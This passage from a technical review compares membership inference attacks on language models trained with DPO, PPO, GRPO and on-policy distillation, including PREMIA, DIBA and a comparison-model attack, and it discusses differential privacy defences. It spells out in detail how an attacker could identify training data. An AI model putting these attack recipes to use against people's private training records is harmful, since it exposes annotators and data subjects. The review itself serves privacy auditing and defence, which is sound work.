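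It is also compatible with the low rate of prompt memorisation in Pappu and colleagues' experiment. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set has 142,770 questions, and 0.5% of them would be about 700. A model could therefore reproduce hundreds of prompts exactly, enough for a paper to show many examples, while failing to reproduce more than 99% of the set.

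## Whether an outsider can tell which preference pairs were used

Even if a model never reproduces a training response, the probability it gives that response may reveal that the response was in the training data. Feng and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using PREMIA, a membership attack they designed for preference data. On pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the attack detected the training pairs of DPO models with an AUROC of about 0.9, but performed close to chance on PPO models. Later studies support the DPO result, though with lower scores. The evidence on PPO is weaker because Feng and colleagues don't say whether PPO's reward model was trained on the pairs that the attack tested.

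### How PREMIA scores a pair

For each response in a candidate pair, PREMIA divides the probability under the trained policy by the probability under a reference model:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score for the whole pair is $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$. In the toy pair, training doubles the probability of the chosen response and reduces that of the rejected one to a quarter of its original value, so the ratios are 2 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. A pair that training had barely affected would have two ratios near 1 and a score near 0. In PREMIA, a high score is a sign that the developer used the pair. The method can also test a prompt with only one of its responses, using that response's ratio.

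The division corrects for text that is likely under almost any model. The natural reference is the supervised fine-tuned model that preference training started from, but a developer may keep that model private. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried the public base model. This lowered the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.79 for chosen Stack Exchange responses and a DPO version of Mistral-7B. General-purpose membership attacks reached at most 0.60 on the same responses. The attacker needs the model's probability for a given text, which is easy to compute from open weights but usually hidden in a chat interface.

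Subtracting raw ratios can give a misleadingly low score when likelihood displacement lowers the probability of both responses. If the chosen response in the toy pair had halved in probability and the rejected one had fallen to a sixteenth, the score would be 0.44 instead of 1.75, although DPO's margin would be the same. Subtracting the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because the result is DPO's margin divided by $\beta$.

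### Results on two datasets

Feng and colleagues trained seven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, using LoRA and 4-bit quantisation to save memory. They trained on 80,000 Stack Exchange examples, where the chosen answer is the one with more votes, and 20,000 IMDb examples, where the chosen response is the one with positive sentiment. They held out other pairs for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for detecting whole pairs used in DPO.

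| Model trained with DPO | Stack Exchange | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The PPO versions of these models all had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, Feng and colleagues report 0.54 in one comparison and 0.50 in another.

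An AUROC of 0.93 is high, but it doesn't determine how confident an attacker could be about a particular pair. If the scores of used and unused pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, an attack that wrongly flagged 1% of unused pairs would catch about 40% of used ones. Among 10,000 candidates of which 100 were used, it would flag about 40 used pairs and 99 unused ones. The real score distributions could make this better or worse. Feng and colleagues report only AUROC, not the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which Carlini and colleagues recommend.

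They expected larger models to leak more. The Stack Exchange results barely show this, since the smallest GPT-2 and OpenLLaMA 7B have the same score to two decimal places. On IMDb, the larger models leaked less.

They attribute this to the IMDb task being too easy for large models. Mistral-7B learned to rank more than 90% of pairs correctly within the first fifth of an epoch. A model that has learned to favour positive reviews will widen the margin on unused pairs about as much as on used ones, which leaves little difference for the attack to detect. DPO also reduces the weight on each pair as its margin grows, so pairs that the model ranks correctly early on have less effect afterwards.

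Votes on Stack Exchange are harder to predict. In one example from the paper, someone asks which grilling tools a beginner should buy. The chosen answer lists a spatula, tongs and brushes, while the rejected one recommends a wide, flat knife and tongs with good teeth. Either could plausibly have been chosen, so a model may need to learn something specific to the pair to rank it correctly. This agrees with Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models have to memorise the exceptions to general rules. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by comparing easy and hard pairs within the same dataset.

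On IMDb, the GPT-2 models also leaked more about long chosen responses than short ones, and more about short rejected responses than long ones. Feng and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning had already trained on the chosen responses, so dividing by the fine-tuned model's probability cancels some of what the policy had memorised. But that would make long chosen responses harder to detect, which is the opposite of what they found.

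The Stack Exchange scores may be too low. According to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, one question can supply up to ten pairs. If pairs from the same question ended up in both the training and evaluation data, some unused pairs would share a question, or even an answer, with a used one. Training on the used pair would then also change the unused pair's score, making the two harder to tell apart.

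### The theoretical argument

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical motivation for expecting DPO to leak more. The first part concerns how closely each method fits the preference data. Let $R^*$ be the highest average reward that any policy could earn on that data. With $\beta$ set to zero, they derive two upper bounds:

$$R^* - R(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r, \qquad R^* - R(\pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_y$$

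Here $\varepsilon_r$ limits the error in the learned reward, and $\varepsilon_y$ limits the error from using a finite sample to estimate an average over responses. They take PPO's larger bound as a reason to expect DPO to fit the preference data more closely.

A tighter bound for DPO doesn't prove that it fits the data more closely than PPO. Suppose the bounds place DPO within 0.2 of the best reward and PPO within 0.3. DPO could still fall short by 0.15 and PPO by only 0.05, and PPO would then fit the data better. A close fit isn't necessarily overfitting either, because a policy that has learned a good general rule will also earn a high reward on pairs it has never trained on.

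Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the KL penalty from the shared training goal, but in DPO's loss it multiplies the log-ratios by zero, so every policy has the same loss of 0.693 and training has no effect. The theory therefore describes an idealised policy that maximises the learned reward, while the experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.4 for DPO and a starting KL coefficient of 0.1 for PPO.

The second part connects a low loss with successful membership inference. It uses an earlier formula for the best possible attack, which gives the log-odds that a training run used an example $z$:

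$$s(z) = \log \int e^{\ell(t, z)/T}\, p(t)\, dt \;-\; \frac{\ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

The loss of the model under attack is $\ell(\theta, z)$, $p$ is the assumed distribution of weights that training might produce, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how random training is. The first term is a baseline for how hard the example is. For a given baseline, a lower loss indicates that the training run more likely used the example.

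Feng and colleagues then argue that DPO's loss on a training pair, defined as the negative of the learned reward, is at least as low as PPO's. They reason that a perfect DPO policy picks whichever of the two stored responses has the higher reward, while PPO samples its own response, which isn't guaranteed to have as high a reward. But PPO can sample any possible response, including ones with a higher reward than either stored one, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't make its loss higher. The argument also assumes that the baseline term is the same for both methods.

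Finally, they derive a lower bound on the log-odds:

$$s(z) \ge \log\Big(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big)^{n}\Big) - \frac{\ell(\theta, z)}{T}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ compares the limit on their average loss with a chosen cutoff for a low loss. The bound relies on the assumptions that no loss is negative and that every combination of losses within the limit is equally likely. There is no reason to expect the second assumption to hold in real training, since some pairs are much harder to fit than others.

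Even under those assumptions, the theorem never guarantees that an attacker can do better than guess. Its lower bound on the attacker's log-odds is the logarithm of a number no greater than 1, minus a non-negative loss, so it is never above zero. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, which the attacker already has before looking at the model. A simpler and better reason to expect DPO to leak more is that it trains on the stored responses, while PPO trains on responses the model generates during training.

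### What the PPO scores can show

In PPO, the preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model. According to the paper's appendix, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO all used the same 80,000 Stack Exchange examples, but it doesn't specify which pairs trained the reward model. The examples came from a part of the dataset named "rl", so the reward model may have trained on a different part. If it did, the labels and rejected responses in the tested pairs never reached the PPO policy, and one would expect an AUROC near 0.5. The experiment would still show that a developer can run PPO on a set of prompts without exposing the stored answers to those prompts, but it would not test whether the reward model passes on its own training data.

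Even if the reward model did train on the tested pairs, PREMIA would still suit DPO much better than PPO, because DPO directly increases the gap between the two log-ratios that the attack compares. PPO might leave traces elsewhere, for example in how the policy responds to a training prompt. General-purpose attacks, which don't favour DPO in this way, found a smaller difference between the methods. On Mistral-7B and the chosen Stack Exchange responses, they scored between 0.55 and 0.60 for DPO and between 0.50 and 0.53 for PPO.

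PREMIA also missed some text that a model had trained on directly. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses for two epochs before DPO or PPO. For the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, PREMIA's AUROC was only 0.53 on those chosen responses, but 0.61 on the rejected ones, which the model hadn't trained on. A PPO score close to 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that the policy retained nothing.

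Some of the small differences among the PPO scores are probably noise. In a comparison of seven attacks on three models, all 84 scores for PPO are 0.5 or higher. If PPO left no trace, about half of them should have fallen below 0.5 by chance. The paper may report each attack in whichever direction worked better, which would also explain the high AUROC for rejected responses under DPO. DPO usually makes those responses less likely, so a low ratio should indicate that a developer used them, but under PREMIA's stated rule a high ratio does.

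The two methods barely differ in one case, GPT-2 Large on IMDb, where the AUROC on chosen responses was 0.61 with PPO and 0.62 with DPO. The similarity may be an accident, but it is a reason not to assume that PPO models always score near 0.5.

PPO and DPO also differed in how strongly they trained the model. DPO ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005, about nine times the rate used for PPO. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between algorithms, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, also suggests that DPO changed the model more. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 7.7, which rose to 11.7 after PPO and 15.0 after DPO. A fairer comparison would match the two policies on their distance from the reference model or on the quality of their answers.

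The preference pairs used to train PPO were harder to detect, with no obvious loss of quality on the available measures. PPO's responses received an average reward of -0.771, compared with -1.035 for DPO's. The same reward model probably guided PPO's training, which would bias this measure towards PPO. PPO's overlap with reference answers was slightly higher than DPO's on ROUGE (0.457 against 0.443) and slightly lower on METEOR (0.449 against 0.466). DPO's answers were more varied.

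Research on other forms of training also suggests caution about the PPO result. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a much stronger membership trace after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where the reward doesn't depend on the stored solution. But *Leaky Students* (2026) found that when a model trains on its own responses with guidance from another model, new responses can reveal training examples that an attack on the stored answers misses. PREMIA tests only the stored answers, so it may miss similar leaks after PPO.

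### Later attacks on DPO models

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between DPO and PPO, but two have applied versions of PREMIA to newer DPO models. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) used OpenAssistant, which has about 14,000 preference annotations on assistant-style conversations. Without privacy protection, the AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.70 for Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five runs with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

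As a control, the study also tested models trained on synthetic pairs instead of the real ones, and these scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on the same test. The attack therefore can't distinguish used pairs from unused ones unless a model has trained directly on one group, so a difference in topic or style is unlikely to have produced the higher scores. Gao and Yang also trained PPO models but attacked only the DPO ones.

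These scores are well below the 0.93 for Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange. The models, data and training settings all differ, so we can't tell which of them explains the gap. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an outsider with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch only about 6% of used pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones. The average risk looks modest at that level, though some individual pairs could still be easy to identify.

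*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* separates used pairs from unused ones more cleanly, because chance decided which pairs the model trained on. The study trained a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 2B for 100 steps on pairs sampled from a pool of 1,000, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Pairs sampled during a run counted as used, and the comparison group came from the rest of the pool. The score was the difference in log-ratios, averaged over the tokens in each response so that length mattered less.

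The average AUROC over three runs was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each run's test compared 83 to 100 used pairs with as many unused ones. These small test sets make the exact figure uncertain, but an average this far above 0.5 is unlikely to be chance. The small number of training steps suggests that the model trained on most of the used pairs only once, and the learning rate was a hundredth of the one in Feng and colleagues' DPO runs. Detectable traces therefore don't seem to require several epochs or a high learning rate.

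In other runs, the researchers added synthetic pairs in which the chosen response withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one reveals it. With the largest number of these pairs, the AUROC was 0.49 on the synthetic pairs but 0.81 on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness pairs. The synthetic pairs all train the same behaviour, so training on some of them probably affects the rest in much the same way. Something similar seems to have happened on IMDb, but here it occurred within a single model. The AUROC over all pairs was only 0.60, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss how exposed the ordinary pairs were.

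### Guessing which response a person preferred

PREMIA assumes the attacker knows which response was chosen. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker has to guess that the chosen response is the one with the larger log-ratio between the trained model and its pretrained base model.

The attacker can often guess correctly even on unused pairs, because people's preferences are partly predictable. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate a memorisation advantage:

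$$\big(A_{\mathrm{train}}(\pi_\theta) - A_{\mathrm{train}}(\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})\big) - \big(A_{\mathrm{test}}(\pi_\theta) - A_{\mathrm{test}}(\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})\big)$$

Here $A$ is the share of preferences that the attacker guesses correctly, and $\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ is a model that didn't train on the labels. Suppose the attacker guesses 75% of training pairs and 65% of test pairs correctly with the trained model, but 52% of both with the prior model. The memorisation advantage is then 10 percentage points. The trained model also raises the attacker's accuracy on test pairs by 13 points, but this gain comes from general patterns, so it doesn't count as a leak.

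After one epoch of DPO, the advantage was 9.8 points on Anthropic's HH data, 7.4 on Reddit summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. The learning rate was only 0.0000005, so this is further evidence that training at a low rate can leave a detectable trace of the preference pairs. An attacker would need many guesses to benefit from an advantage of this size, but an annotator who labelled hundreds of political questions could give them that many.

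DPO may not account for all of the attack's advantage. The standard pipeline first fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses alone, which already favours them over the rejected ones. Since the attack compares the finished model with the pretrained one, its score includes the effects of both stages. Measuring the advantage after fine-tuning and again after DPO would show how much each contributes. Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as a simple check, not the strongest possible attack. A stronger one, such as a version of LiRA-J, might recover more labels.

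## Traces left by training on the model's own responses

PREMIA's near-chance scores on PPO models may mean that those models retained little of the preference data, or only that testing stored responses doesn't reveal what they retained. Two studies looked for traces in the model's own responses instead. One trained on problems whose answers a program can check, and the other on feedback from a second model. Because neither used preference pairs, their results bear on PPO and token-level rewards only by analogy. In both studies, attacks on stored answers usually did little better than guessing, but attacks on newly generated responses often succeeded.

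### GRPO and automatically checked answers

GRPO is a variant of PPO that works without a value network. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

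Every token in the response gets this advantage, and the policy update is much the same as in PPO. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has -0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Maths datasets often supply a worked solution with each problem, but GRPO's loss doesn't contain that text. *From Representation to Readout* describes a small test of whether an attacker could use the solutions to detect which problems a model was trained on. The researchers included 64 competition problems in a set of 640 training prompts and held back another 64. A simple attack based on the model's loss on the worked solutions had an AUROC of 0.908 after two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, but 0.494 after a matched amount of GRPO. GRPO raised the loss on the solutions to the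 training problems by 0.56, but the loss rose by almost exactly the same amount for the held-back problems, so the attack couldn't distinguish the two groups.

The model's success rate did differ between the two groups. Before training, it succeeded in 14.1% of its attempts at the training problems and 13.2% at the held-out problems. Afterwards, the figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. More than half of the increase in the gap came from the model getting worse at the held-out problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. The result is some evidence that training left a trace in the model's behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of the trace's size.

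### DIBA: comparing behaviour before and after training

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), a fuller attack based on the same idea. The attacker has a prompt but no response, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on that prompt. The attack requires token probabilities from both the trained model and the model it started from, and a program that checks answers.

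The attacker samples eight responses from each model and compares their success rates. The attacker also measures how far the trained model has drifted on the responses it now writes. If $q$ is the starting model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, one measure of drift is the average of

$$q - 1 - \log q$$

over all the tokens. This is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. For c in the toy pair, whose probability doubled, it is 0.19. A small classifier combines the success rates and drift measures into one score, after training on prompts that the attacker already knows to be used or unused.

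Liu and colleagues tested DIBA on Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. They trained the models on competition maths with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. The table compares DIBA's AUROC with that of the best attack based on likelihood or entropy. The last three columns split the prompts by how often the model solved them before and after training.

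| Model | Best other attack | DIBA | Always solved, before and after | Never solved, before or after | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.588 | 0.713 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.598 | 0.749 | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.606 | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.912 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.645 | 0.819 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.937 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA identified between 7.3% and 15.4% of the training prompts, while the other attacks identified at most 1.6%. The evaluation had only 508 prompts, so a rate of 0.1% allows no false positives and the exact figures are uncertain. The success rate after training raised the AUROC most, but by itself it identified almost no training prompts at this threshold. Training also improves the model on easy prompts it never saw, which makes them look like training prompts. The confident detections depended on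 the drift measures.

DIBA did little better than guessing on prompts that the starting model already solved every time. GRPO's advantages are zero on such prompts, so training on them barely changes the model. This exception may not carry over to preference training, because a learned reward model gives nearly every response a slightly different score, which leaves no real equivalent of a solved prompt. GRPO would divide even small differences in score by their standard deviation, and the model would keep learning from them.

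However, the training ran for an unusually long 60 epochs, whereas Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs made a single pass over the prompts. DIBA's accuracy at detecting training prompts started near chance and improved as the model's success on those prompts rose above its success on new ones. On an easier set of problems, the GRPO-trained 7B model's reward rose from 0.47 to 0.89 on training prompts but only from 0.44 to 0.57 on new ones, and DIBA detected the training prompts almost perfectly. Stopping before such a gap opens would probably leave much weaker traces.

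A stronger KL penalty gave little protection against DIBA in most runs. The main exception was the 3B model trained with GRPO, where detection at the strict threshold fell, but that model's reward had dropped almost to its starting level, so it had learned very little. Adding noise to the model's outputs before sampling helped modestly. Having another model paraphrase each response was more effective, cutting the AUROC for the GRPO models to between 0.55 and 0.59. But this works only if outsiders are limited to a text interface, since anyone with the weights can skip the paraphrasing.

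Liu and colleagues did not test PPO, and they excluded preference-based training because it has no objective check on whether a response succeeded. An attacker without the developer's reward model would have to rely mainly on drift. Even a successful attack would reveal only that the developer used the prompt, not which response an annotator preferred.

### Feedback from a teacher that sees the answer

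*Leaky Students* studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, here a larger model from the same family. The student writes a response from the prompt alone. The teacher is given the prompt and a private reference answer, and at every position in the student's response it gives a probability for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, the prompt might be a description of a medical case, and the reference answer a doctor's confidential notes on it. The student never trains on the notes themselves, but they influence the feedback on every token.

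To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Give the student the prompt and the reference answer, and sample eight new responses.
2. Train eight comparison models in the same way as the student, using similar data that doesn't include the record. At each token of the new responses, subtract the highest log-probability among the comparison models from the student's. All the models see only the prompt and the response so far.
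3. Count positive gaps in full and negative gaps at 4% of their size, then average over the tokens and responses.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_k$ for the comparison models and $s_t$ for the prompt plus the response so far, the gap and the score for each token are

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \max_k \log \pi_k(y_t \mid s_t)$$

$$\mathrm{score}_t = \max(d_t, 0) - 0.04\,\max(-d_t, 0)$$

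If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the highest probability from any comparison model is 0.2, the token adds 0.69 to the total. If the two probabilities are reversed, the token subtracts only 0.03.

Comparing the student with models that learned the same task separates the effect of one record from that of the training as a whole. Some positive gaps still arise by chance. Ignoring ties, a student that had never trained on the record would score higher than all of eight similar models at about one position in nine. Chance leads and shortfalls are both larger where the models differ more, so subtracting a small part of the shortfalls roughly cancels the chance leads. This correction raised the average AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

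The experiments covered five student models of roughly two to four billion parameters, each trained separately on maths, medical questions and programming, giving 15 target models. Each test used 512 training records and 512 unused ones. The attack's AUROC ranged from 0.826 to 0.966 and averaged 0.875, compared with an average of 0.614 for the strongest existing attack on each model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack identified between 21% and 74% of the training records.

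On one of the maths models, a simple attack using the loss on the reference answer had an AUROC of only 0.516. Averaging the loss over new responses did no better, at 0.502, because the signal was concentrated in a few tokens. Only 7.08% of the tokens had positive gaps, and some of these came from records not used in training. About 83% of the largest gaps came from training records.

The attack needs both new responses and trained comparison models. InfoRMIA, an earlier method that also uses comparison models, averaged about 0.59 on the reference answers and 0.826 on the new responses. But when the researchers used only the student's starting model for comparison, the average on the new responses was 0.520.

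One of the weaker attacks measures how much more likely the reference answer became under the student than under its starting model, which is close to PREMIA's test of a single response. All 15 models leaked substantially, but this attack's AUROC on them was between 0.47 and 0.55, almost the same range as PREMIA's on PPO models. PREMIA's results may therefore not rule out leakage from PPO models. They don't show that the PPO models leaked either, since PPO's reward model scores responses without seeing a private answer to the prompt.

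### LoRA and differential privacy

The researchers tested two defences on the smallest Qwen student. One was training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. The other, DP-LoRA, also limits how much any one record can contribute to an update and adds random noise. These steps provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much including one record can change the result of training. The parameter ε sets this limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. In this test, ε was about 8. The table gives the attack's AUROC and then the student's improvement over its starting model in percentage points.

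| Training | Maths | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.916, +5.00 | 0.966, +3.98 | 0.847, +0.57 |
| LoRA | 0.646, +2.50 | 0.787, +2.46 | 0.659, +0.14 |
| DP-LoRA | 0.490, +1.67 | 0.504, +0.04 | 0.510, +0.07 |

LoRA reduced the leakage considerably but lost between 38% and 75% of the improvement. DP-LoRA reduced the attack's success to chance but left almost no improvement on medical questions or programming. Its 1.67-point gain in maths is weak evidence of improvement, because it amounts to only four more correct answers out of 240 (30 questions with eight attempts at each). The results don't show whether LoRA leaks less than full training at the same level of improvement. The researchers could have checked this by attacking an earlier version of the fully trained model.

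Full training might also have made the preference data easier to detect in Feng and colleagues' PPO and DPO models, which used LoRA.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

An AUROC of 0.875 for distillation doesn't show that it leaks more than PPO or less than DPO, because the figures come from attacks with different requirements. The attacker in *Leaky Students* knows the full record, the teacher, the starting model and the training settings, and can train eight comparison models on similar data. PREMIA needs the preference pair and one existing reference model. DIBA needs only the prompt, but its classifier learns from prompts already known to be in or out of the training data. *Leaky Students* also tests DIBA on its own models and reports an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.62.

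The distillation attack still works when the attacker has less information. With one comparison model instead of eight, its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. On one maths model, sampling responses without the reference answer lowered the AUROC only from 0.916 to 0.880. An attacker who could see the student's most likely next token but no probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, but needed roughly 4,000 to 8,000 queries per record.

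The choice of data can matter more than the training method. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on the released OLMo 2 models, using matched sets of used and unused texts. The more effective attacks averaged 0.50 on DPO data, 0.74 and 0.90 on two sets of maths problems from the reinforcement-learning stage, and 0.88 on maths problems from an earlier stage of ordinary next-token training. Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of data, so the scores aren't good evidence that reinforcement learning leaks more than DPO. Their attacks weren't designed for preference pairs, so the DPO figure doesn't contradict PREMIA's results.

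Their benchmark also raises doubts about how well attacks based on a model's behaviour work outside controlled experiments. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a model to solve a problem in two different ways and compare its uncertainty at each token of the two solutions. Very similar patterns may mean that the model settled on one line of reasoning during training. In their own experiments, this method detected problems from the training data that likelihood attacks missed. On the DPO and reinforcement-learning data in OLMo 2, however, Shi and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.47. The released models may have trained on each problem too lightly for the attack to work, or the attack may depend on details of the original experiments.

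### Sparse and dense feedback

GRPO gives each response a single reward, while the teacher in distillation gives a full set of probabilities at every token. This denser feedback can carry more information, but the two main studies can't show whether it leaks more, because they also differ in their data, models, length of training and attacks. The more important difference is that GRPO's reward depends only on the final answer, while the teacher is given the whole private text.

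The choice of teacher seems to matter as well as the density of feedback. In *Leaky Students*, two students received feedback on every token, one from a larger teacher and the other from a frozen copy of itself that could see the reference answer. After 100 training steps, the AUROC was 0.877 with the larger teacher and 0.699 with the copy. The two students trained on different samples of problems, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

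In *OP-Print*, Li and Wang (2026) also studied models that learn from copies of themselves, and varied the form of the feedback. The student either matched the copy's probabilities for every possible next token or received one number for each token it had written, much like a token-level reward. Their attack measures how much the trained model's predictions change when it can also see the reference solution. A small change suggests that the model has already learned what the solution contains. On three Qwen models, the better version of this attack had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.61 with the full probabilities and 0.57 to 0.58 with one number per token. Reducing the feedback therefore made little difference to the attack's success, although the attack was fairly weak in both cases and used no trained comparison models.

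These results make leakage plausible for token-level reward models trained on preferences, but give little indication of how much to expect. A DPO model that supplies token rewards, as in RTO, resembles the distillation teacher because it scores each token the policy generates. But it isn't given the stored response while scoring, so it can pass on only what it memorised in training. The traces should therefore be weaker than those left by a teacher that is given the private answer.

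None of these studies compares sparse and dense rewards with everything else held constant. Zhong and colleagues' three versions of RTO would suit this test because they differ only in when the policy receives the DPO scores. A researcher could attack all three using the same comparison models and see whether earlier feedback makes the preference pairs easier to detect. The policies would need to perform equally well at the time of the attack, because denser rewards made them learn faster.

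## Reducing leakage, and which training stage needs protection

In the distillation experiments, DP-LoRA reduced the membership attack to chance but left little of the improvement from training. How much improvement is lost to such protection depends partly on how many training stages use the private data. With PPO, the preference pairs can be used only to train the reward model, whereas DPO uses them in every update of the policy.

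### Differential privacy

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the same limit as in the DP-LoRA test, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The limit holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) explains that a membership attack's true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of unused records can catch at most 2.7% of used ones when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the guarantee rules out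 almost nothing. Known attacks may still fail at that level, as the one on DP-LoRA did.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each preference pair is a record and one person contributes $k$ pairs, that person's $\varepsilon$ is $k$ times as large. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per pair would become about 41 per person, which gives no real protection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* instead defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in all of one user's labels.

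The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary gradient descent in two ways. It clips each record's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise $z$ to the sum over a randomly drawn batch $S$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g_i \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + z\Big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Here $m$ is the expected batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. In DPO, clipping probably limits unusual pairs most, because they keep a large weight the longest. That should reduce memorisation of them, but it also makes unusual preferences harder to learn.

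### Which stages need noise

Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same privacy guarantee, provided that the computation doesn't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing.

If a developer trains PPO's reward model with DP-SGD and takes the prompts for PPO from another source, the policy learns from its own responses and the reward model's scores. The differential privacy guarantee for the preference pairs therefore covers the policy too, however long it trains. The developer could also release the reward model, which would be risky without DP-SGD.

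The guarantee fails if the pairs also enter training by another route, such as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Ivison and colleagues reused the pairs' prompts in PPO, and in that case the reward model's guarantee would still cover the labels and responses, but not the prompts. Choosing the final checkpoint by testing it on the private pairs would also reuse the data.

DPO and TDPO have no private intermediate model, so the developer has to train the policy itself privately. TDPO's sequential KL depends only on each preference pair's text, so the developer can clip its gradient together with the rest of that pair's gradient.

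The table applies the rule to each method, assuming that the developer wants to protect whole pairs and does no earlier fine-tuning on them.

| Method | Stages that must train privately | Stages that inherit the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, prompts from another source | Reward model | Policy |
| PPO, prompts from the pairs | Reward model, policy | None |
| PPO with Q-RM, prompts from another source | Token-level reward model | Policy |
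| RTO, prompts from the pairs | DPO model, reward model, policy | None |
| DPO or TDPO | Policy | None |
| TGDPO | First DPO model, final policy | None |
| Iterative DPO, new prompts and responses only | Preference model | Policy |

When two stages train on the same pairs, their privacy losses add up. TGDPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in each stage would have a total $\varepsilon$ of 2 under the simplest accounting. Splitting the pairs between the stages avoids this but leaves each stage with less data.

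*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023), the first study of private PPO for language models, explains why adding noise only to the last stage is not enough. DP-SGD's privacy accounting assumes that a record affects only the batches that contain it. If the reward model is trained without differential privacy, every PPO batch depends on all the reward model's training pairs. Wu and colleagues therefore used DP-SGD for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, with separate data for each.

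Cho and Sun add noise only to the reward model and don't train the policy on its scores. The reference model generates several responses, and the private reward model ranks them. This keeps the noise out of the language model, where it could make answers worse than before training. On HH-RLHF with Gemma-2B-IT, the method did better than earlier private methods at every privacy budget tested, but it requires generating and scoring several responses for each answer.

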